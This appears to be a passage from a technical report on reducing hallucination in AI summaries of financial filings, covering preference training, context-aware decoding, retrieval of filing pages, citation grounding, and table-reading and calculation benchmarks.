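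Shah and colleagues' results suggest that a model's memory is most likely to conflict with a filing for large companies and recent years, where models most readily produce a figure. The study did not test whether memory overrides the filing, since the models had no filing to read. Its 10% margin is also too loose for a summary. Tarnbrook's superseded figure of $401.3 million would count as a success because it is within 10% of the restated $397.1 million.

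### Neglect of the middle of long inputs

Transformers process their input using attention, which weights the earlier tokens each time the model computes the next one. The weights sum to one, so the relevant sentence in a long filing shares that weight with all the other text. Many models have favoured the beginning and end of the input.

Nelson Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a question and 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. Accuracy was about 76% when it came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it came last. With no passages at all, the model scored 56%, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle. Current models accept far longer inputs, and those figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is now, but it may not have gone away. Wang, Wang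 and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, still list long inputs and the order of the material among the weaknesses of summarisation models.

Annual reports are badly arranged for such a model. The notes that explain a restatement or redefine a division are often deep inside the document, while the headline figures are near the front. A model that misses the note may report a superseded figure, or fill the gap with what it learned in training.

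### Training on faithful and unfaithful pairs

Preference training shows a model two responses to the same input and adjusts the model to favour one of them. Developers often use it to make models more helpful, with people or other models choosing the better response. But annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this bias carries over into the training signal. Training for faithfulness requires pairs in which the preferred response is a faithful summary and the rejected one is an unfaithful summary of the same document.

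A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss over many pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(f | x) / π₀(f | x)] − β log [π(u | x) / π₀(u | x)] )

Here x is the document, and f and u are the faithful and unfaithful summaries. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a summary, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss ties the new model to the old one. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the faithful summary and halves that of the unfaithful one. With β set to 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

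Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, applied DPO to small models at JPMorgan. Small models suit a bank because it can run them on its own machines when regulation or security rules out sending documents to an outside service. The researchers made the unfaithful summaries by taking good ones, replacing names and other specific details with false values, and rewriting some sentences to add unsupported material. They then trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and measured faithfulness on a summarisation test, where a higher score is better.

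| Model size (parameters) | Original model | Fine-tuned on good summaries only | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The unfaithful examples helped only the two smallest models. At 3 billion parameters and above, ordinary fine-tuning on good summaries did just as well. Size mattered much more than training method. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the best 0.5-billion-parameter one, so a bank with the hardware for a larger model should probably start with that.

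The gain also depended on how the researchers damaged the summaries. When the rejected summaries contained only false details, the smallest model scored 0.71, slightly worse than before training. It reached 0.77 only when they also contained a small amount of unsupported rewriting. Heavier rewriting brought the score back down to 0.71, perhaps because the model learned to recognise a difference in style. Using three rejected summaries for each good one did not help either. After DPO, an LLM judge rated the smallest model's summaries slightly more complete but slightly less coherent.

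### Penalising only the unfaithful words

Most words in an unfaithful summary are usually correct, but DPO treats the rejected summary as a unit, so it can also lower the probability of correct phrases. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, aimed the penalty at the faulty words. Four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked the spans that the source did not support, which produced 111,897 training examples. GPT-4o judged 83% of the smallest model's dialogue summaries unfaithful, compared with 30% of the largest model's.

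The researchers compared three ways of using the marked spans, each combined with ordinary training on clean summaries. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked words by adding log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model assigns to an unfaithful word. Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p) instead. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds part of the first copy's parameter change to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

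Gradient ascent worked only at a very low weight, and higher weights left the model unable to write coherent text. This is probably because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the model can always reduce its loss by suppressing the word further. The unlikelihood term levels off at zero, so the model gains little by suppressing a word that is already improbable. Unlikelihood training was the most stable of the three methods across different weights.

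The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved most with task vector negation. AlignScore is an automatic measure of agreement with the source, with a maximum of 1. Compared with fine-tuning on clean summaries alone, negation raised the model's AlignScore from 0.900 to 0.924 on CNN/DailyMail news, from 0.900 to 0.928 on SAMSum dialogues and from 0.906 to 0.935 on XSum news. On SAMSum, GPT-4o's rating of the model's consistency rose from 4.58 to 4.76 out of 5.

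These gains are modest, and the GPT-4o ratings are less reliable than AlignScore because GPT-4o was also used to select the spans to penalise. A model could improve its rating by learning to match GPT-4o's judgements, including the mistaken ones. A third measure, BARTScore, mostly got worse. Huang and colleagues disregarded it because it rewards high word probabilities, which their training deliberately lowers. They did not check the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels or compare their methods with DPO.

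### Context-aware decoding

Decoding is the step that turns a model's scores into a choice of next word. Context-aware decoding changes that step and leaves the model alone. The software runs the model twice for each word, once with the source document and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with source − α × score without source

The score without the source shows what the model would write from memory, and α sets how much of that score to subtract, with no effect at α = 0.

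Suppose a model is summarising Tarnbrook's release and has written "Revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $". It learned the original figure of $401.3 million in training, but the release gives the restated $397.1 million. In this invented example, each figure counts as a single word, they are the only possible next words, and α is 0.5.

| Next word | Score with source | Score without source | Adjusted score | Usual probability | Adjusted probability |
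|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 40% | 71% |
| 401.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 60% | 29% |

The usual method gives the remembered figure the higher score. After the adjustment, the restated figure scores higher because the release raised its score much more. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), by Weijia Shi and colleagues, introduced this adjustment and reported a 14.3% improvement in factuality measures for summaries written by Meta's LLaMA.

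The adjustment helps only when the model's memory and the document disagree. If the model confuses Sensors revenue with Controls revenue, the adjustment may boost both figures, because both come from the release. A high α can also harm good text. If a correct word scores 4.0 with the source and 3.9 without it, and a poor alternative scores 2.0 and 0.0, ordinary decoding gives the correct word a probability of 88%. With α at 1, the adjusted scores are 4.1 and 4.0, so the two words become almost equally likely. Connecting words are at particular risk, because a model can predict them well without the document.

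### Choosing among candidate sentences

Wang and colleagues also leave the model unchanged, but they work with finished sentences. Their system has a model write several summaries of the same document and pools all the sentences. It scores each sentence for coverage (how well it captures the main content) and for factuality (how likely the source is to support it). It then looks for the set of sentences A that maximises

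Σ (a × coverage + b × factuality) − r × Σ (similarity between each pair)

with no more than B sentences in the set. The second term stops the system from choosing the same fact twice, and the weights a, b and r set the balance. The version behind the main results replaces that term with another measure of variety. The software finally puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source, without rewriting them.

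The method relies on supported facts recurring across drafts more often than invented ones. With Llama 3 8B, the score from MiniCheck, which detects unsupported claims, rose from 76.0 to 87.6 on CNN/DailyMail and from 60.5 to 83.2 on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles. On the FaithBench articles, it rose from 47.5 to 73.3. BART, an older and more faithful summariser, had less room to improve and went from 95.0 to 97.7 on CNN/DailyMail.

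Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of these gains may come from using one automatic factuality score to choose the sentences and related scores to grade them, which makes their human test important. In 100 blind comparisons, annotators preferred the selected summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 versus 4.03 out of 5) and slightly lower for coherence (4.36 versus 4.42). Only one person judged each pair. The largest improvement was in conciseness, so some of the preference may have been for shorter text.

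The effect on coverage is unclear. Word overlap with the reference summaries fell from 39.0 to 26.4 for Llama 3 8B on CNN/DailyMail. That could reflect missing content or different wording, and the annotators rated the selected summaries as more relevant. The system cannot restore a fact that every draft left out, and an error that every draft repeats may look well supported. Moving sentences between drafts adds another risk in finance. If "Revenue fell 3%" refers to Controls in one draft, it becomes wrong when placed after a sentence about the whole company.

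### Access and computing cost

A user who reaches a model only through an API (the interface for sending requests to a developer's servers) cannot change its parameters or decoding, and so cannot use most of these remedies.

| Remedy | What it requires | Extra computing | Available through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on faithful and unfaithful pairs | Control of training, and a set of pairs | One training run | Only where the developer offers it as a service |
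| Span-level fine-tuning | Model parameters, a custom loss and labelled spans | One training run | Generally not |
| Context-aware decoding | Scores for every possible next word | Up to about twice as much for each summary | Generally not |
| Generating and selecting sentences | Several drafts and a factuality scorer | Several times as much for each summary | Yes |

Training a small model can take little compute. Huang and colleagues updated only 4% to 8% of the parameters and trained on each example once. Preparing the examples is harder, particularly for a bank, whose filings differ greatly from the news stories and chat messages in the public training sets.

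## Giving the model the right evidence: retrieval, prompts and citations

A bank that can't retrain a model still controls what goes into its prompt. The most common way to supply evidence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt with the question. The model can then copy a figure from the page instead of generating it from training data. This works only if the search finds the right page, and searches of annual reports often miss it.

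### From an annual report to an answer

The annual reports that companies file with the SEC, known as 10-Ks, are typically 100 to 300 pages long, according to *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (2026). Suppose an analyst asks how much Tarnbrook's Controls revenue fell in fiscal 2026. The figures are in a long table deep inside the 10-K, in thousands of dollars, with columns for 2026 and 2025. The Controls row shows 655,200 and 672,400, so revenue fell by $17.2 million, or 2.6%.

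The software starts by splitting the report into chunks. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) used chunks of 1,000 tokens, each repeating the last 200 tokens of the previous one. Any stretch of up to 200 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one chunk, but many financial tables are longer. If the split falls inside Tarnbrook's table, the Controls row can end up in a chunk without the column headings, which give the year and unit for 655,200. The model might then report revenue of $655,200, or mistake the 2025 figure for the 2026 one. Spörer notes that human annotators can also miss the header or a footnote on the previous page when a keyword search in a PDF takes them to half of a table.

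Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the question, and the software ranks the chunks by their similarity to it:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Searching by similarity of meaning is a poor way to find figures for the right year. Tarnbrook's 2025 report has a table with the same row names and almost the same layout as the 2026 table, so the two tables' vectors will be very close. Other companies' filings cause similar confusion. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) notes that standardised wording across firms can lead a chunk-based search to the wrong passage.

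Many systems then re-rank the results. A second model reads the question together with each of the top 20 or so chunks, and the software keeps the best five. This is slower but more precise than comparing vectors. Re-rankers can still rank boilerplate too highly. On one test question in *FinSAgent*, about the main risks facing the electric-car maker Zeekr, a rival system's re-ranker placed generic text about Chinese listing rules and the company's Cayman Islands structure above passages on its dependence on sales in China.

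*FinSAgent* reduces the score of suspected boilerplate with this formula:

new score = re-ranker score × (1 − 0.3 × risk)

A small trained model estimates the risk from clues other than meaning, such as how many search methods found the chunk. In the Zeekr case, boilerplate kept 71% to 73% of its original score and the useful passages kept about 77%. Because this difference is small, the formula can only reverse the order of chunks whose original scores were close.

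Finally, the software pastes the remaining chunks into a prompt with the question and instructions, and the model writes an answer, often with citations. The chunks need labels that give the company, filing, fiscal year and page. Without these labels, the model may have no way to tell last year's table from this year's.

### How often the search misses the page

Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, measured how much evidence a search misses. They took 150 questions from FinanceBench, a public benchmark of questions about company filings, and retrieved five chunks for each. They checked whether the chunks came from the right filing and what share of the evidence pages the chunks covered.

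| Search method | Right filing found | Evidence pages found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25, a standard formula) | 32% | 7% |
| Embeddings | 88% | 34% |
| Embeddings and re-ranking | 87% | 41% |
| Embeddings, hypothetical passages and re-ranking | 93% | 46% |
| Page scorer trained on filings | 95% | 55% |
| Embeddings, searching only the right filing | 100% | 60% |

Most retrieval errors come from failing to find the right pages within a filing. Even when the researchers specified which filing to search, the software missed 40% of the evidence pages.

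The "hypothetical passages" method has a language model write four imaginary excerpts that answer the question, then searches with the average of their vectors. The excerpts may contain invented figures, but these never reach the final prompt. The method probably helps because an imaginary excerpt looks more like a filing than a question does. Other common adjustments found fewer of the evidence pages than embeddings alone. Combining keywords with embeddings found 23%, and spelling out abbreviations and fiscal years in the question found 27%.

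The page scorer is an embedding model that Kobeissi and Langlais trained to match questions with whole pages. It picks 20 pages, and the software then searches for chunks only within those. This was the best method overall, but on earnings calls it found only 10% of the evidence pages, compared with 36% for the best standard method. The test included only 14 questions about earnings calls, and the training data contained few earnings calls.

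Better pages led to better answers, but a weak model can still answer wrongly when given good evidence. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, came within about 3% of the right figure on 12% of the numerical questions with the best standard search and on 30% with the page scorer. That rose to just 34% when the software searched only the correct pages.

### Better retrieval or a better model?

Spörer tested stronger models on Financial Touchstone, a benchmark with 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from 22 countries. All 20 models received the same five chunks for each question. The reports average about 168,000 tokens, so five chunks are roughly 3% of a report.

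When the chunks contained enough information, the models answered 77.9% of questions correctly on average. On the 575 questions where the chunks lacked enough information, accuracy was 12.0%. It was above zero partly because an incomplete set of chunks can still include the main figure. Retrieval accounted for 48.9% of all failures, misunderstanding by the model for 44.7% and hallucination for 9.1%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap.

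Spörer infers that better retrieval could improve accuracy more than a better model could, and that a mid-ranked model with a strong search might beat the best model with the simple search. The published figures give this some support. They imply that the average model got about 65% of all questions right. Perfect retrieval would raise that to about 78%, if the 575 questions are otherwise no harder than the rest. Switching to the most accurate model tested, but keeping the simple search, would raise it to about 74%.

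But perfect retrieval isn't available, and by the same arithmetic, a new search would have to fix about two-thirds of the retrieval failures just to match the gain from switching models. Spörer also tried passing ten chunks, re-ranking them and prompting with one chunk at a time, and found no meaningful gain for the extra computation. The inference is most useful to a firm that already has the best model, since it could still gain about 15 points from perfect retrieval.

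A model does not always hallucinate when retrieval fails. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was 0.08% on questions with sufficient evidence and 0.17% on all questions, so it rarely invented claims when evidence was missing. These rates are low partly because Spörer counts it as an error, but not a hallucination, when a model takes a real figure from the retrieved text and attaches it to the wrong year.

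### Putting the whole document in the prompt

Some models now accept more than a million tokens, so a firm could skip the search and give the model the entire report. Every table then keeps its header, and no page is left out. But this costs more, the many similar figures can distract the model, and models tend to neglect the middle of long inputs.

*FinSAgent* compares the two approaches on FinanceBench, with an LLM judge scoring correctness from 1 to 5.

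| Evidence given to the model | Correctness |
|---|---|
| Chunks from a plain embedding search | 2.21 |
| The whole 10-K | 2.98 |
| Chunks from *FinSAgent*'s planned search | 3.32 |

The planned search divides the work among five agents, which cover areas such as legal risks and financial figures. Each agent reads summaries of the relevant sections before writing its search queries. Reading the whole filing worked much better than a plain search but slightly worse than the planned search, and the judge rated only 44.8% of the whole-filing answers fully correct.

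The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the answers in both search systems, while an unnamed "frontier" model read the whole filings. Several of the researchers work at SimpleWay.AI, which collaborated on the system. The planned search still uses about 53,000 tokens per question, roughly a third of an average report in Spörer's collection, compared with about 5,000 for five plain chunks.

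For an earnings release or a single call transcript, putting the whole document in the prompt seems better than retrieval. It also suits summaries, because there is no specific question to search with and five chunks would leave out most of the document. Retrieval is more useful for questions that span several years or companies, because the filings together may not fit in the prompt.

### Graph-based retrieval

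Plain search treats each chunk separately, which is a weakness when an answer depends on facts in several places. Graph-based retrieval tries to connect those facts. In the process that *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes, a model first extracts entities and the links between them from the documents. The software then finds the part of this graph that is relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from it. In a graph of Tarnbrook's filings, the Controls division might be linked to its revenue in each year, the plants it runs and the note that explains a restatement.

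The results on filings are mixed. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) cites earlier work in which graphs reduced both hallucinations and token use on tests based on FinanceBench, and in which combining graph and vector search beat using either alone. But in *RIT-RAG* (2026), graph systems that did well on another dataset performed very poorly on FinanceBench. The extraction step had broken tables into fragments, and about a fifth of the entities in the graph were bare numbers. A search for Controls revenue is unlikely to find an entity named "655,200", and the models hallucinated when the evidence wasn't retrieved.

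*FinSage* (2025) also reports unsatisfactory results from two popular graph systems, GraphRAG and LightRAG. The settings may partly explain this, since the researchers had GraphRAG extract organisations, people, places and events, and none of these categories covers a line item or a fiscal year.

Graphs can also lose detail. *A2RAG* (2026) warns that they tend to record which things are related but omit the qualifiers that determine whether a statement is correct. A link from Tarnbrook to operating income of $57.8 million is wrong without the word "adjusted". So it is safer to use a graph to locate the evidence and then give the model the original table or paragraph.

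### Instructions in the prompt

A typical prompt for work with filings tells the model to use only the passages supplied, to infer nothing they don't state, and to say when information is missing. The first instruction is meant to keep out remembered figures, and the second to prevent invented causes. The third gives the model an alternative to guessing, but prompts often omit it. Kobeissi and Langlais asked their model for accurate and well-supported answers but did not tell it what to do when the passages lacked the answer, even though their search often missed the right page.

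Instructions change how likely an output is, but they can't rule one out, as was clear when Llama 4 Scout changed the battle date.

JurisTech (2026), a company that sells lending software, tested how much a small change in a prompt's wording matters. It gave eight models 15 general knowledge questions with correct answers, followed by 30 multiple-choice questions on science and finance in which every option was wrong. One finance question asks for a food stall's return on equity but omits the size of the owner's share. The neutral prompt was "Answer questions:" and the truthful one was "Answer truthfully and honestly these multiple choice questions:". The models graded one another's anonymised answers, and another model combined the grades.

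| Model | Neutral prompt | Truthful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very good | Very good |
| GPT-5.5 | Very good | Good |
| Grok 4.20 | Good | Good |
| GPT-5.4 | Fair | Very good |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fair | Good |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Bad | Fair |
| GLM 5.1 | Bad | Poor |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Very bad | Very bad |

Three models improved, two got worse and three stayed the same. This is a small vendor test with no human graders, and a change of one grade could be noise. GLM 5.1's decline also depends on an odd scale, which ranks "poor" below "bad" even though "poor" describes a model that at least acknowledges missing data. Under the truthful prompt, GLM 5.1 acknowledged missing data more often, but then offered "likely intended" answers based on made-up values.

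The test had no source documents, and neither prompt told the models to decline when information was missing, so it is weak evidence about the stricter instructions a bank would use. But the wording that helped GPT-5.4 most did nothing for MiMo V2.5 Pro, so a bank should retest its prompt whenever it changes models.

### Real citations that don't support the sentence

There are two common ways to produce citations. In one, the software numbers the passages in the prompt and asks the model to put the number of the supporting passage after each statement. The model generates that number as it generates any other token, so it can pick the wrong passage. In the other, the model writes its answer first, and the software then attaches the most similar passage to each sentence. This can make a sentence the model wrote from memory look as though it came from that passage.

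Software can easily confirm that a cited passage exists, but the passage may not support the sentence that cites it. Suppose a model writes that the Leeds closure caused Tarnbrook's restructuring costs and cites the earnings release. The release is real and mentions both the closure and the costs, but it doesn't connect them, and a hurried reviewer who clicks on the citation could miss that.

Lawyers have studied this problem more closely than accountants have. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call a statement "ungrounded" if it has no citation and "misgrounded" if its citation does not support it. Their example of a misgrounded answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. LexisNexis, a legal research company, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its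 AI tool. Magesh and colleagues point out that this was true only in that the links led to real documents.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem in daily work with AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, which produced reasonable-sounding text but often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test should examine how each important claim relates to its authority, including whether the authority applies to the right place and date. A financial version would check the company, period, unit and accounting basis, because an answer can cite a real filing from last year for a figure that the company has since restated.

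### Tests of tools that retrieve and cite

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three tools on a reporter's task in July and August 2025. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the US effort to ban TikTok, and asked the tools five questions, from broad to very specific, using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents. One of them checked the answers sentence by sentence.

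Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The response-level rate was 13% for Google's NotebookLM, which retrieves passages and cites them, and 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. This is limited evidence that citations help, because NotebookLM's figure is 2 responses out of 15. If all three tools were equally prone to hallucinate, chance alone would produce a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two about 15% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about whether ChatGPT or Gemini gave only ten responses. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional. Retrieval alone can't explain the gap either, because ChatGPT also retrieved passages, while Gemini read all the documents in its prompt.

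The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added unsupported descriptions, such as claiming that an article was for a general audience, or presented one person's opinion as fact. A summary of an earnings call might similarly report an analyst's worry about margins as the company's position, and a reviewer who checked only the figures would miss the error.

Magesh and colleagues ran a larger test of three legal research tools between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly in advance and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, so the rates combine errors of factuality and faithfulness. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one-sixth of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research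 on a third.

Answer length and refusals explain part of the difference. Westlaw's answers had more room for error because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, which kept its hallucination rate down.

Many of the errors came from misreading a real case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. The text of the law appears in that decision, so a search for similar wording would find the decision.

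All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its hallucination rate and made retrieval look more helpful. When they counted only the questions each system answered, neither Westlaw's tool nor Ask Practical Law AI was significantly more reliable than GPT-4. The tools still hallucinated, and the study leaves some doubt about how much retrieval helped.

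The tools have changed since 2024, and later tests have used different tasks or products. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to test newer Westlaw and Lexis features that survey the law in all 50 states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, both below a standard retrieval system. Those scores may be somewhat unfair because the official answer key had omissions. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only when assessing STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, which raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

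Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT with three specialist tools on 200 legal research questions, using answers collected in July 2025. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 81%. ChatGPT, which searched the open web, was about as accurate as the specialist tools, but its sources were weaker. The comparison included no tools from Westlaw or LexisNexis, and vendors could withdraw before publication.

Errors still reach court filings. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, a US appeals court in April 2026 found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

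## Numbers, tables and calculations

A model that has the right page can still read the wrong cell of a table, miscalculate, or attach the wrong label, period or unit to a correct figure. Suppose an analyst asks how much Tarnbrook's revenue grew in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The right answer is 3.9%, measured against the restated figure for the year before.

| Error | What the model might write | Remedy |
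|---|---|---|
| Wrong cell | Growth of 2.8%, using the superseded $401.3 million | Keep the headings with each figure and record which cell the model used |
| Wrong calculation | Growth of 4.9%, using the right two figures | Have a program do the arithmetic |
| Wrong label, period or unit | Growth of 3.9% "in the first quarter", or revenue of "$412.6 billion" | Store each figure together with its name, period and unit |

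A reader can't always tell from the finished sentence whether the model read the wrong row or named the wrong division. A model that writes "Controls revenue was $251.0 million" may have looked for Controls and read the Sensors row by mistake, or it may have looked for Sensors, read the correct row, and then written the wrong name.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measured how often small models misread filings. Ten open-weight models with 7 to 21 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions about recent SEC filings, with three pages supplied for each question. The models had to give the figure, its scale, the page and a word-for-word quote containing the figure. Software rejected any answer whose quote was not on the page or did not include the figure.

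Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed these checks. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% used a figure from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% gave the wrong item. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025, one model quoted the correct line, which had four figures, but answered −$2,874 million instead of $3,145 million. The test required no arithmetic, so it does not show how common calculation errors are by comparison.

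Other tests have found similar misreadings. In *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), systems found the right table but read the wrong row. Many lookup errors in *TABVERSE* (2026) also came from choosing the right column but the wrong row.

### FAITH

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested table reading and calculation together in *FAITH*. They hid a number in a sentence from a company's 10-K and asked a model to recover it from the report's tables. In Tarnbrook's case, the sentence might be "Order backlog fell by ___". The model also saw the sentences on either side and the sentence that introduced each table. The hidden number served as the answer, so nobody had to write an answer key.

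The method works only if the hidden number has one correct value, agrees with the tables and can be worked out from them. The prompt stated whether to give a percentage or an amount, to narrow the possible answers. The scoring software ignored differences in format and rounded the model's answer and the hidden number to the precision of the less exact one.

The test has four levels of difficulty:

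- **Direct lookup:** the answer is in a single cell, such as Sensors revenue.
- **Comparison:** the answer compares one measure across periods or categories, such as the fall in order backlog.
- **Two-variable calculation:** the answer combines two measures, such as operating income and revenue to give the operating margin.
- **Multi-variable calculation:** the answer needs at least three measures or several steps. Adding restructuring costs to operating income and dividing by revenue gives Tarnbrook's adjusted margin of 14.0%.

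Financial experts checked and labelled a small set of 300 numbers from nine companies. The main set has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies in the S&P 500, whose reports had about 19 tables each. For this set, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled numbers by whether a reader could work them out from the tables, and the researchers kept only those on which all three models agreed. In the small set, the three models agreed on 287 numbers, and their label matched the experts' for 276 of them.

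The researchers tested eight models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and eight open-weight models. The table gives results for four of the 16, with the small set first and the main set second.

| Level (numbers in each set) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup (212; 1,606) | 97%, 92% | 96%, 97% | 94%, 91% | 66%, 35% |
| Comparison (58; 635) | 91%, 94% | 93%, 83% | 88%, 90% | 36%, 41% |
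| Two-variable (22; 135) | 95%, 96% | 82%, 94% | 73%, 78% | 32%, 53% |
| Multi-variable (8; 10) | 6 of 8, 9 of 10 | 3 of 8, 8 of 10 | 3 of 8, 3 of 10 | 0 of 8, 1 of 10 |
| All numbers | 95%, 92% | 93%, 96% | 90%, 89% | 56%, 37% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity affects reliability more than anything else. The small set mostly supports this, but the main set is less clear, since Llama did better there on two-variable calculations than on lookups. This may be partly because the complexity labels in the main set didn't come from an expert. Each number got the level most often chosen by the models that answered it correctly. The hardest level also has too few numbers to rank models.

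Claude Sonnet 4's lead on the main set is doubtful too. Its scores by level imply an overall score of 92% or 93%, not the published 96%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The selection method also favours the three models used to choose the questions, because the main set leaves out every number that any of them classed as unanswerable.

Many of Llama's errors were in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these alone would have raised its score on the main set from 37% to 58%.

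One of the harder questions was what a fund had paid for a 90% interest in a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed part of the money. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the mortgage from a table, subtracted it from the price and took 90% of the remainder, which gave the correct $20.2 million. The other two models multiplied correctly, so a calculator would not have helped them.

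### Newer models

These scores are from 2025 and do not describe current models. Nandula's test suggests that small models have quickly improved at reading filings. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, gave the right figure with a valid quote for 59% of the answerable questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, scored 66%, and Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, scored 83%. Newer models do not always score higher, though. IBM's Granite 4.2, from August 2026, scored 73%.

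The small models remained weak on figures for business segments and figures in prose. On average, the ten ranked models got 46% of the segment figures and 41% of the figures in prose right, compared with 79% of current-period figures in the main financial statements. Reasoning before answering reduced the number of undetected wrong answers for all five ranked models that had a reasoning mode, but they generated 8 to 67 times as much text.

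Wrong-column errors may be disappearing from some simple tasks. In *ExBind* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images, chose the right table cell in 63 of 120 cases. All 57 errors were in the right row but the wrong column. The newer Qwen3-VL-4B made no errors on the same cases.

*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested whether larger models could find a single figure by searching. With access to a structured financial database, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% of 500 questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 90.6% and GPT-5.2 89.2%. With web search alone, they scored 19.8%, 69.2% and 70.8% respectively. Claude's score was so low partly because its search tool returned only snippets of pages, and it often stopped without answering.

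The database made far more difference than the choice of model, but the test favours the database because the questions came from it. Both researchers also work for Daloopa, which sells the database. Developers have since released newer versions of these models.

### Delegated calculation

A model that works out a growth rate in prose may get the digits wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had the model write a short program instead and let a computer run it. A system for writing financial summaries could use the idea like this:

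1. The model finds the two revenue figures in Tarnbrook's release and writes a program:

```
revenue_q3_2026 = 412.6
revenue_q3_2025 = 397.1
growth = (revenue_q3_2026 / revenue_q3_2025 - 1) * 100
```

2. An interpreter, the software that executes code, runs the program and returns 3.9033.
3. The system rounds the result and inserts "3.9%" into the summary.
4. The system links "3.9%" to its operands, $412.6 million and $397.1 million, and to their places in the release, so a reviewer can check both.

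In this version, the model still has to copy the two figures into the program and could enter 421.6 by mistake. If the figures are in a database, the model can instead write a query that fetches them, but it still has to choose the right ones.

In early tests, having GPT-4 write programs raised its accuracy from 58% to 74% on FinQA, a benchmark of calculation questions about company reports. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on financial questions to the models' trouble with large numbers.

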